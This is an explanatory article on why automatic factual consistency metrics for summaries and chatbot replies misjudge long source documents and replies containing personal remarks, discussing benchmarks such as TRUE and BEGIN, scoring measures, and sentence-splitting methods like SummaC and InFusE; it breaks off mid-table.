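# Why long inputs and personal or opinion statements defeat factual consistency metrics

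## How factual consistency is checked and scored

Factual consistency metrics automatically check whether a source text supports a generated text, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply. Language models write fluent sentences that their sources do not support, and they write far too many for people to check by hand, so developers leave most of the checking to software. The metrics work reasonably well when the source is short and the generated text sticks to facts. They make more mistakes when the source is long, and they often reject replies that contain an opinion, a personal remark or small talk.

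Suppose a transport authority's 90-page annual report gives this year's bus passengers on page 6, this year's tram passengers on page 41, and last year's figures for both in a table near the end. The sentence "Trams overtook buses this year" in a summary would be correct, but no single page shows it. A metric that compares the sentence with one passage at a time will find no support for it, and a metric that can take in only the first few pages will miss the tram figures. More generally, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) note in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* that the details behind a summary of a long document can lie hundreds or thousands of tokens apart (a token is a word or a piece of one).

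The other failure occurs in conversation, where a metric may wrongly reject a factually correct reply because it includes a personal remark. In one example from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a chatbot has a passage explaining that philately is the study of stamps. It replies that it has never heard of stamps, but knows that "philately" refers to the study of them. The factual half of this reply is correct.

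### What counts as consistent

The grounding text is the passage or document that a generated text is based on, and the target text is the summary, reply or answer being tested. *TRUE* defines a target text as factually consistent if all its factual information agrees with the factual information in the grounding text, whether or not that information is true in the world. If a news article gets a politician's age wrong, a summary that repeats the wrong age is consistent, and one that silently corrects it is not. The definition is this strict because judging whether a statement is true in the world depends on what the checker knows and believes, whereas two people can settle whether a passage supports a sentence by reading the passage.

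In the models that write the text, staying within a document is also a separate ability from knowing facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro at answering from a supplied document (74.2% to 69.0%) but lower on questions answered from memory (63.2% to 76.4%).

The definition covers only "factual information", and a footnote in *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat. Other researchers treat these differently, so the same friendly reply can be labelled consistent under one rule and inconsistent under another.

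### The families of metric

One short reply can show how the main kinds of metric work. It comes from *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), which collected errors by dialogue systems. The grounding text, a sentence from Wikipedia, begins "Coffee is slightly acidic and has a stimulating effect on humans" and then names caffeine as the cause. The system replied that coffee is very acidic and has stimulating effects on humans. The reply has one error ("very") and one supported fact.

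**Word overlap.** The oldest metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or word sequences that two texts share. The reply in its original wording has ten words, and seven of them occur in the grounding text, for a score of 0.7. Correcting "very" to "slightly" raises the score only to 0.8. The consistent paraphrase "the drink is mildly acid and stimulates people" shares only two of its eight words with the grounding text, so it scores 0.25, far below the false reply. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on these metrics, including an experiment in which ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. Later metrics such as BERTScore compare learned representations of words instead of spellings, which helps with paraphrase, but they still often fail to distinguish fluent false statements from true ones.

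**Entailment models.** Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To use an NLI model as a metric, researchers supply the grounding text as the premise and the target text as the hypothesis, and take the model's probability of "implies" as the score. For the coffee reply, that probability should be low, since "slightly" rules out "very". Some metrics run the model on pairs of single sentences and combine the results. Entailment is close to factual consistency but not identical, because it applies to every part of the hypothesis, including personal statements. For example, nothing in a passage about philately implies that the speaker has never heard of stamps.

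**Question-based metrics**, such as *Q²*, are based on the idea that a question about a faithful reply should get the same answer from the grounding text as from the reply.

1. The metric picks out the names and noun phrases in the target text. Here these include "coffee", "stimulating effects" and "humans".
2. A question-writing model produces a question to which each phrase is the answer. For "coffee" it is "What is very acidic?" The metric then tries the question on the target text itself, and drops it if the original phrase does not come back.
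3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the grounding text. It can also return no answer.
4. The metric compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. For anything else an entailment model does the comparison, with the question attached for context, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles". Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and in the open case the metric falls back on word overlap.
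5. The average over all the questions is the score of the reply.

If every step works, "What is very acidic?" gets no answer and scores 0, while the questions about the stimulating effects and the humans score 1 each. The average is 0.67, above the 0.5 cut-off that Honovich and colleagues used to illustrate yes-or-no decisions, so the reply would pass despite its error. Averaging has this effect whenever a small mistake appears among correct details. Using the lowest score instead would catch the mistake, but it would also reject more good text, since one badly written question could cause a reply to be rejected. Even with averaging, 77.3% of the metric's decisions on Honovich and colleagues' labelled replies were right, compared with 65.3% for a plain entailment model.

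**Trained checkers.** Researchers can also train a small model specifically to check factual consistency, but it is hard to find enough realistic errors to train it on. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses GPT-4 to generate them. One of its two methods splits a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing all the sentences. It then writes the document again with one sentence left out. The claim stays the same but its label changes from supported to unsupported, so a model can learn the difference only by checking every fact and combining sentences. A checker trained this way should label the coffee reply "unsupported", since one unsupported fact is enough. The best version has 770 million parameters and came within a point of GPT-4 on the paper's benchmark at about a four-hundredth of the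 cost.

**LLM judges.** An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether the grounding text supports the target text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes several such prompts. With one of them, the judge labels each sentence of a reply as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not needing support. The last label is for opinions, greetings and questions. The judge should mark the claim that coffee is "very acidic" as contradictory and the claim about its stimulating effects as supported. The whole reply then fails, because one ungrounded claim is enough to fail it.

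In 2026 several companies also released "decision models", which return a verdict with a probability and write no text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* that five of these models cost 0.5% to 10% as much per item as OpenAI's gpt-6-sol used as a judge. The best of the five matched gpt-6-sol's accuracy on replies that strayed from a supplied source.

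### How researchers test the metrics

Researchers usually test a factual consistency metric by comparing its scores with human judgments. Annotators read a grounding text and a target text, then mark whether the target is consistent with the grounding. Earlier studies mostly measured whether a metric ranked whole systems in the same order as people did. A metric can do that and still misjudge many individual replies, so *TRUE*, a benchmark built from eleven older datasets, scores metrics one example at a time.

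The most active leaderboard today is LLM-AggreFact, which grew out of *MiniCheck* and now has 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a balanced accuracy (explained below) of 79.51 for their own commercial system, against 79.45 for the best published entry as of 15 November 2026. Guessing scores 50 on this measure. Their 95% interval is about two points wide and includes the scores of the whole top five, so the order of those five means very little.

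The human labels also contain errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16% were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change which models scored best.

Long answers are also harder to check than single facts. In *DocScope* (2026), five recent LLM judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on single facts, and their agreement with people, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human ratings of full answers, and both models scored only about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1 (explained below). The models and data differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but a judge has more chances to make a mistake when an answer contains more claims.

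Researchers can also test a metric with fewer labels by changing a text in a known way and checking how the score changes. Gharsallah and colleagues added more and more factual errors to correct answers in four steps, which should steadily lower a sound metric's scores. Mujahid and colleagues reworded summaries without changing their meaning, which should hardly affect the score.

### ROC AUC, balanced accuracy and F1

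Most metrics score a text between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it passes. Suppose a metric scores five replies that people have already labelled.

| Reply | Human label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | consistent | 0.9 |
| B | consistent | 0.7 |
| C | inconsistent | 0.6 |
| D | consistent | 0.4 |
| E | inconsistent | 0.2 |

ROC AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent reply scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting as half. There are six such pairs here (A, B and D, each against C and E). The consistent reply scores higher in five and lower in one, D against C, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of one class that the metric correctly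 flags against the share of the other that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance defined above.

Balanced accuracy needs a threshold. It is the average of two rates, the share of consistent texts that pass and the share of inconsistent texts that fail:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{consistent texts passed}}{\text{all consistent texts}} + \frac{\text{inconsistent texts rejected}}{\text{all inconsistent texts}}\right)$$

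With the threshold at 0.5, two of the three consistent replies pass and one of the two inconsistent ones fails, so balanced accuracy is (0.67 + 0.5)/2 = 0.58. Raising the threshold to 0.65 makes C, the other inconsistent reply, fail too and lifts balanced accuracy to 0.83, even though the metric's scores haven't changed. A low balanced accuracy can come from a bad ranking or from a badly placed threshold, and ROC AUC helps to tell which.

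F1 concerns one class at a time. Take the job to be finding inconsistent replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are inconsistent, recall is the share of inconsistent replies that get flagged, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the metric flags replies D and E. Only one of these is inconsistent, and the metric misses one other inconsistent reply, so precision, recall and F1 for the inconsistent class are all 0.5. F1 for the consistent class is 0.67. Macro-F1, the mean of the two F1 scores, is 0.58.

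Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead badly because most generated text is consistent. Jacovi and colleagues tested each of their judges with seven prompts on about 400 human-labelled answers. With one prompt, GPT-4o was right 83.7% of the time but passed 98.4% of the ungrounded answers. Approving every answer would have given slightly higher accuracy. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy with that prompt, calculated from the reported error rates, was 50.1%, about the same as flipping a coin. With a stricter version of the sentence-by-sentence prompt described above, plain accuracy fell to 80.5% while balanced accuracy rose to about 75%.

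(A warning for anyone reading the papers: some authors treat "consistent" as the positive class and others treat "inconsistent" as positive, so a "false positive" may be a good text rejected or a bad one let through. "False alarm" for the former and "missed error" for the latter are safer.)

### What the scores are for

Even balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a metric makes. In tests by Liu and colleagues of consistency with a supplied source, Perplexity's decision model and gpt-6-sol tied at a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. Perplexity's model wrongly flagged 3.2% of good replies and missed 31.5% of bad ones, while gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%. If 100 of 1,000 replies were bad, Perplexity's model would wrongly flag about 29 good replies and miss about 32 bad ones. gpt-6-sol would miss only about 6 bad replies but wrongly flag about 259 good ones, so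 nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong.

How much missed errors and false alarms matter depends on how the metric is used. Some companies put a metric between the model and the user to block unsupported answers. In that setting, a missed error reaches someone who may act on it, and a false alarm withholds a correct answer. When a person reviews the flagged answers, Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker.

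Developers also use the scores to filter training data, removing examples that look unsupported. Losing some good examples is tolerable if the losses are random. But if the metric tends to mark personal remarks as unsupported, the filter removes friendly replies along with false ones, and a model trained on the remaining data will tend to sound drier for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Comparing models has the same weakness. False alarms don't change the ranking if they lower every model's score equally, but a chatty model will trigger more of them than a terse one. A terse model can also gain an unfair advantage by being vague, since a vague answer contains little that could be wrong. The FACTS benchmarks therefore disqualify answers that fail to address the request, such as a summary of wind power's pros and cons that includes only that it is clean but has "some challenges too".

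## The first large tests: TRUE and BEGIN

Two benchmarks from 2022 supplied the first broad evidence of both failures. TRUE tested twelve metrics on eleven datasets, and even the best struggled with long sources and personal statements. BEGIN tested eight metrics on chatbot replies, and they did much worse when the source was longer. The metrics in both benchmarks are now several generations old, and the "long" sources had only a few hundred words. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used sources of up to 94,000 characters. Large language models still fail at such lengths. When *LongNovel* (2026) tested them on summaries of novels, some flagged an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence.

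### The three best metrics in TRUE

TRUE's datasets cover news summaries, dialogue, paraphrases, and claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Their original labels included 1-to-5 ratings and "not enough information", which *TRUE* converted to "consistent" or "inconsistent". The conversion was strict. In the SummEval dataset, for example, a summary counts as consistent only if all three expert annotators gave it 5 out of 5.

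Three metrics did clearly better than the rest:

- **ANLI**, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that reads the whole source at once, had an average ROC AUC of 0.815.
- **SummaC** runs a smaller entailment model on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. It keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages them. It reached 0.814.
- **Q²**, the question-based metric, rebuilt with larger models, reached 0.807.

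The next best metric scored only 0.722. Averaging the scores of the top three gave 0.860, which suggests that the metrics tend to fail on different examples. In 85% of the cases where the average was right and at least one of the three was wrong, only one was wrong.

### TRUE's length test

For the length test, *TRUE* pooled every dataset except VitaminC, which was large enough that it might have distorted the results. It sorted the examples into six bins by source length, sampled 1,000 from each, and computed the ROC AUC of the three best metrics (ANLI, Q² and SummaC) in each bin. All three declined beyond 200 tokens, including SummaC, whose sentence-by-sentence method should help with long text. *TRUE* counted tokens before splitting words into pieces, so 200 tokens is about 200 words, well under a page. Surprisingly, ANLI and Q² still had a ROC AUC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500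 tokens.

Truncation doesn't explain the decline, at least for ANLI and Q², because both accepted inputs of up to 2,048 word pieces and most of the articles are far shorter. Chance is also a poor explanation. With 1,000 examples split evenly between the two labels, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, which matters when comparing neighbouring bins but not for a decline that continues over several.

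The bigger problem is that the type of text changes along with the length. These are the ten datasets in the test, with the ROC AUC of each metric on the whole dataset:

| Dataset | Type of text | Median source length (tokens) | Share consistent | Q² | ANLI | SummaC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 21 | 44% | 0.897 | 0.864 | 0.882 |
| Q² dataset | dialogue | 21 | 58% | 0.809 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
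| DialFact | dialogue | 22 | 39% | 0.861 | 0.777 | 0.841 |
| BEGIN (early version) | dialogue | 23 | 34% | 0.797 | 0.826 | 0.820 |
| FEVER | factual claims | 44 | 35% | 0.884 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| MNBM | news summaries | 287 | 10% | 0.687 | 0.779 | 0.713 |
| QAGS-CNNDM | news summaries | 325 | 48% | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| QAGS-XSum | news summaries | 339 | 49% | 0.709 | 0.838 | 0.781 |
| SummEval | news summaries | 367 | 82% | 0.788 | 0.805 | 0.817 |
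| FRANK | news summaries | 550 | 33% | 0.878 | 0.894 | 0.891 |

Dialogue sources have at most 174 tokens, paraphrase sources at most 37, and FEVER sources at most 286, so almost all examples with sources longer than 200 tokens are news summaries. FEVER makes up 43% of the pool, and all three metrics do well on it. They do badly on MNBM, the largest of the news datasets. Replacing FEVER examples with MNBM examples would therefore lower the scores even if length had no effect.

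Within the news datasets, scores don't fall as the articles get longer. FRANK has the longest articles, yet all three metrics do better on it than on any other news dataset. They also do better on it than on any dialogue dataset, even though the dialogue sources are about a twenty-fifth as long. Most of the sources above 500 tokens come from FRANK and MNBM, so FRANK probably accounts for much of the surprisingly good result in the longest bin.

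Metrics' high scores on FRANK may be partly an artefact, because it mixes summaries from two news collections. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found at least one factual error in 92% of the one-sentence summaries from XSum, but only 43% of those from CNN/Daily Mail. A metric can therefore look good simply by giving XSum summaries lower scores. When they plotted two metrics against human judgments, the slope was much steeper across the pooled data than within the output of a single system on a single collection, and for one metric the slopes within those groups were almost flat. They recommended correcting for the system and the collection before reporting a correlation.

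TRUE's length bins have no such correction, and pooling can inflate ROC AUC a great deal. Take 100 summaries from SummEval, 82 of them consistent, and 100 from MNBM, 10 of them consistent. Imagine a useless metric that gives every SummEval summary 0.8 and every MNBM summary 0.3. Within either dataset its ROC AUC is 0.5. In the pool there are 92 consistent summaries and 108 inconsistent ones, which make 9,936 pairs. The consistent summary scores higher in 82 × 90 = 7,380 pairs and ties in 2,376, so

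$$\text{ROC AUC} = \frac{7380 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2376}{9936} \approx 0.86$$

The two datasets overlap in length, so they share bins. The datasets with short sources have more similar shares of consistent text, which leaves less room for this kind of inflation. The metrics may therefore decline more steeply on any one type of text than TRUE's curve suggests. The change from FEVER to news has the opposite effect, making the decline look too steep, and the published curve can't separate the two effects.

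The model inside SummaC was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. *TRUE* therefore left FEVER out of its headline averages but kept it in the length test. Keeping it there gives SummaC an unfair advantage on short sources and exaggerates its fall on longer ones.

The test shows only that three good metrics from 2022 did worse on news articles than on much shorter passages. To show that length was responsible, researchers would have to lengthen a source while keeping the claim and its evidence the same. Later tests have looked more directly at what causes the decline.

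### Wrong labels and personal statements

TRUE also examined 80 examples where all three of the best metrics disagreed with the human label, and 100 where one or two of them did. The label was wrong in 35 of the 80 and 27 of the 100, compared with 10 of 100 examples drawn at random. This makes sense, because a label is more likely to be wrong when three different methods all disagree with it. Wrong labels explain 62 of the 180 apparent failures, far more than any other cause TRUE counted. Subtle inconsistencies explain 21, such as a reply that calls "philately" a French word when the source calls it the English version of one.

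Wrong labels now seem to be common in some of the datasets in *TRUE*, although the paper concluded that a high rate of them was peculiar to the hard examples. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of four large language models relabel 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts who had seen neither label settled the case. The original labels were wrong for 6% of the examples from PAWS, 8% from VitaminC, 17% from MNBM and 21% from BEGIN. In one of the BEGIN errors, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "inconsistent".

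TRUE's figure of 10 in 100 may be lower because VitaminC makes up 60% of its examples and so would make up most of a random sample. The two datasets with the worst labels are important for the two failures, because MNBM supplies many of the long sources and BEGIN is one of the three dialogue datasets. Some of the decline on news articles may therefore be label error. Length alone doesn't determine label quality, though, since BEGIN has very short sources and the worst labels of the four.

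Correcting the labels also changes the checkers' scores. On Nahum and colleagues' examples, GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The higher score probably overstates GPT-4's performance somewhat, because the experts reviewed only the examples where the group of models, which included GPT-4, disagreed with the label. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the group's answer, and wrong labels that the group agreed with stayed wrong.

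The finding about personal statements rests on much less evidence. Of the 180 hard cases, 62 were dialogue replies, and in 10 of these a metric seems to have failed because of a personal statement. In one of the 10, the source supports gradual exercise and a type of talking therapy for some patients. The reply repeats this accurately and adds that the speaker is "going to try that for now". ANLI and SummaC both rejected the reply, and *TRUE* suggests that the added remark was the reason. Q² has an advantage here because it builds its questions from names and noun phrases, and the remark contains few of these.

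Personal statements account for ten of the 62 hard dialogue cases, or 16%. This doesn't mean that metrics reject 16% of all chatbot replies for being personal, or that they reject 16% of personal replies. Calculating the share of personal replies rejected would require knowing how many the metrics accepted, which TRUE didn't count. If, for example, a third of all dialogue replies caused an error in at least one of the three metrics, and the 62 cases were typical of these, personal statements would be to blame in about one reply in twenty. The sample is also small, so even if the 62 cases were a random draw from all the hard dialogue cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 27%.

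The choice of data may have hidden part of the problem. DialFact supplies 82% of TRUE's dialogue examples, and *TRUE* used only the DialFact replies that annotators had marked as factual rather than personal. This excluded most purely personal replies, though replies that mix a fact with a personal remark could still be included.

TRUE gives a handful of convincing examples of personal remarks misleading entailment models, but no reliable estimate of how common such errors are. The scores by dataset don't provide one either. Q² beats ANLI by 8 points on the Q² dialogue set, as one would expect if personal remarks mislead entailment models. But it also beats ANLI by 8 points on DialFact, which should contain far fewer such remarks, so something else must be contributing.

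### BEGIN

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues introduced BEGIN in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) and greatly expanded it in 2022. TRUE uses the early version, which has replies from two systems trained on one collection of conversations. The full version has 12,288 replies from four systems and three collections. Annotators marked each reply as supported by its source, unsupported or generic. A generic reply, such as "Sounds good", conveys no factual information.

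The metrics could not separate generic replies from unsupported ones. A reply such as "Sounds good" makes no claim that could be false, but it shares no content with the source, so a metric that looks for shared words, similar meaning or entailment will give it a low score, just as it would an invented fact. A single scale from "unsupported" to "supported" cannot represent a reply that needs no support. TRUE avoided this problem by counting BEGIN's generic replies as inconsistent, which seems to conflict with its own exemption for chit-chat. No classifier that *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* tested exceeded an F1 of 46% with the three labels. Guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%.

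The metrics also relied on shortcuts and did not reliably distinguish replies that paraphrased the source from replies that the source did not support. In TRUE's results on the early version of BEGIN, counting shared words gave a ROC AUC of 0.864, better than ANLI, SummaC or Q². On average, TRUE measured a word overlap of 0.55 between supported replies and their sources, against 0.21 for unsupported ones, by far the largest gap in any of its datasets. Chatbots of that period often copied their source when they were faithful to it, so a metric could score well on BEGIN largely by detecting copied words.

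BEGIN's evidence about length comes from comparing its three collections, whose sources average about 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. The metrics' scores and their F1 were both lower on the two collections with longer sources. This comparison is better controlled than TRUE's, because every example is a dialogue reply and the same four systems wrote replies for each collection. But it compares only one collection with short sources to two with long ones, so any other difference between them could produce the same result.

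There are large differences. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked two linguists to judge 200 human-written replies from each collection:

| Collection | Average source length (words) | Wholly unsupported replies | Partly supported replies | Share of unsupported content that is personal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 27 | 19.7% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
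| CMU-DoG | 215 | 61.4% | 5.1% | 56.2% |
| TopicalChat | 300 | 46.8% | 17.1% | 61.5% |

"Personal" here covers opinions, feelings, thoughts and experiences. The collections with longer sources contain more unsupported replies, and a larger share of the unsupported content is personal. People wrote these replies, while BEGIN's were generated by models that were trained on these collections and tend to reproduce their patterns. A metric that does worse on TopicalChat than on Wizard of Wikipedia may do so because the source is about eleven times as long, because the replies contain more personal talk, or both. BEGIN can't separate these causes, so its evidence that length makes metrics fail is confounded by personal statements.

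F1 is also hard to compare across datasets because it depends on how common each label is. The same audit found that the source supported 61.5% of replies from CTRL, a dialogue system trained to stay close to its source, on Wizard of Wikipedia but only 30.5% on CMU-DoG. A checker that passed 80% of supported replies and 20% of unsupported ones, regardless of source length, would have an F1 for the supported class of 0.83 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.71 on CMU-DoG. The 12-point drop would look like a failure on long sources, although the checker was equally good on both datasets. ROC AUC would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the mix of labels.

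## Splitting long documents into small pieces

Entailment models may struggle with long sources because researchers trained them on short ones. Many also accept only a few hundred words and ignore the rest. If length is the problem, a metric can cut the source into pieces, compare each piece with the claim and combine the scores. This often helps when the support for a claim is in one place, but it also introduces errors, which grow as the source and summary get longer.

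### Why a long premise causes trouble

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, trained an entailment model called SeNtLI on five standard datasets whose premises average between 17 and 80 tokens, or roughly one to three sentences. The sources in a common benchmark of news summaries average 679 tokens, and the contracts in ContractNLI, a legal dataset, average 2,409. Perhaps one sentence in eighty of a contract bears on a given claim, and a model trained on short pairs has seen few examples in which most of the text is irrelevant.

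Input limits make this worse. Many entailment models accept at most 512 tokens, and the usual practice is to cut off the rest. Sentences in these news articles average about 30 tokens, so only about the first 17 fit. If the evidence for a true claim is in the eighteenth, the claim appears unsupported. Raising the limit requires much more computation, which grows with the square of the input length in a standard transformer. Checking pieces separately requires computation that grows only in proportion to their number.

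To measure how much length hurts performance, Schuster and colleagues took claims of at most 20 tokens from DocNLI, a dataset with long premises that come mostly from news. SeNtLI did well even on premises much longer than those in its training data, but its performance fell sharply near the input limit. On premises of more than 512 tokens, its F1 was 0.21, and checking the source sentence by sentence raised this to 0.41. Losing the end of the document seems to have hurt this model more than the unfamiliar length did.

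The harm from cutting off a document depends on its type. In news articles the main facts usually come first, and on DocNLI a model with a 512-token limit reached an F1 of 0.61, against 0.44 for a model designed for long inputs (which was also smaller). In a contract the decisive clause can be anywhere, so the same limit works badly.

### How SummaC works

The best-known splitting method is SummaC, one of the three strongest metrics in TRUE. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, started from the finding that entailment models failed on documents of 50 or more sentences. (Documents of that length are also about three times the usual input limit, so the cut-off may have caused the failure.) Their method scores every pair of source and summary sentences, keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages these. If the source has $M$ sentences, the summary has $N$, and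 $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ implies summary sentence $j$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}$$

In Laban and colleagues' own example, the source has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of them unsupported:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
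| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.67, and it would be 0.985 without the unsupported sentence. When Laban and colleagues gave an entailment model the whole source and the whole summary at once, it missed the error, putting the probability of entailment at 0.91. Unlike a single score for the whole text, the table also shows which summary sentence failed and where the source supports the others.

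On six datasets of news summaries, SummaC had an average balanced accuracy of 72.1%. A model that read whole documents scored 61.3%, and the best earlier method, a question-based metric, scored 69.4%. But the whole-document model and SummaC used different entailment models, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting. Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces while keeping the entailment model fixed. They did this once with a model trained only on MNLI, a general entailment dataset, and once with a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC:

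| Unit of source | Unit of summary | MNLI only | MNLI and VitaminC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting greatly improved the first model but did not help the second. VitaminC's premises are only slightly longer than MNLI's (an average of 43 tokens, compared with 28), so the second model had not learned from long documents either. But VitaminC pairs claims with nearly identical pieces of evidence, some supporting the claim and some refuting it, which may have taught the model to pick out the relevant detail. The two models also have different architectures, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Either way, on news articles of ordinary length, using a better entailment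 model helped as much as splitting did.

Because SummaC keeps only the highest score for each summary sentence, one mistaken score can decide the result. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that sorts all the scores for each summary sentence into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to convert the counts into one number. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%, but the gain did not carry over well to other data. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, the trained version scored 71.3% when each dataset had its own threshold and 62.1% with one fixed threshold, while the original version fell only from 70.4% to 67.9%.

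### Larger pieces

Later metrics kept SummaC's rule but used larger pieces. AlignScore, a 2023 metric built on an entailment-style model with a 512-token limit, splits the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words. It scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. The two smaller versions of MiniCheck use chunks of about 400 tokens, and the best version uses chunks of about 500 words. These sizes suit MiniCheck's training documents, which average under 200 words and never exceed 500.

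A larger chunk lets the model combine neighbouring sentences. When Tang and colleagues tested SummaC for *MiniCheck*, they gave it paragraphs instead of sentences, because most claims in their benchmark depend on several sentences. SummaC became faster and more accurate.

Chunking lets a metric accept a source of any length, but the metric's accuracy can still vary with length. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) tested AlignScore on two sets of claims about academic papers, each with a version of up to 4,000 tokens and a version of up to 16,000. With the longer version, AlignScore's ROC AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.594 on one set and rose from 0.718 to 0.752 on the other. The paper also introduced LIM-RA, a checker that splits text in the same way but was trained on about a tenth as much data, which had been cleaned. LIM-RA beat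 AlignScore on all four versions, but its ROC AUC fell with the longer version of both sets, from 0.714 to 0.607 on the first and from 0.825 to 0.796 on the second.

Agarwal (2024), in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, considered AlignScore's 512-token limit inadequate and trained models to read up to 2,048 tokens without chunking.

### Putting sentences back together

A fixed chunk can combine only sentences that are close together, but SeNtLI can combine sentences from anywhere in the document. It first scores every source sentence separately. An optional second stage then joins the few sentences with the highest entailment scores and the few with the highest contradiction scores into a short text, and runs the same model on that text. On ContractNLI, this second stage raised the average F1 score for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.528, although the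 model had not been trained on contracts.

Schuster and colleagues also tested SeNtLI on only the clauses that people had marked as relevant, leaving out claims that the contract neither supported nor contradicted. SeNtLI then scored 0.782, higher than the 0.736 of a model trained on whole contracts. SeNtLI judged claims well when given the right sentences, so much of the difficulty lay in finding those sentences.

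SeNtLI joins the same number of sentences for every claim. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, argued that a simple claim needs fewer sentences than a complex one. Their metric, InFusE, chooses the number for each claim:

1. It scores each source sentence as a premise for the summary sentence, then swaps the two texts and scores them again. It ranks the source sentences by the sum of the two entailment scores. The swap helps with a source sentence that covers only part of the claim, because the claim may imply the source sentence even though the source sentence doesn't imply the whole claim.
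2. It starts a premise with the top-ranked sentence and runs the entailment model.
3. It adds the next sentence and runs the model again, for as long as the probability of "neutral" keeps falling. A falling probability means that the added text is helping to settle the question.
4. When that probability stops falling, it drops the last addition and keeps the entailment score from the step before. The average over all summary sentences is the score of the summary.

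A variant first splits each summary sentence into simpler ones and takes the lowest of their scores. One summary sentence in the paper states that Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge to a pilots' strike, and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the challenge but not the 1,000 flights. On the paper's rescaled scores, the article's sentence about the challenge scores 0.37 against the full claim, but 7.81 against the half about the challenge. Splitting the claim lets the metric match the supported half to its evidence and score the invented half separately.

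Zhang and colleagues also assembled DiverSumm, a set of 563 summaries from five collections, most of them with long sources. The ROC AUC of each method was:

| Collection | Average source length (tokens) | Averaged chunks | SummaC | SeNtLI | InFusE | InFusE with split sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChemSumm (chemistry papers) | 4,612 | 0.502 | 0.544 | 0.501 | 0.541 | 0.593 |
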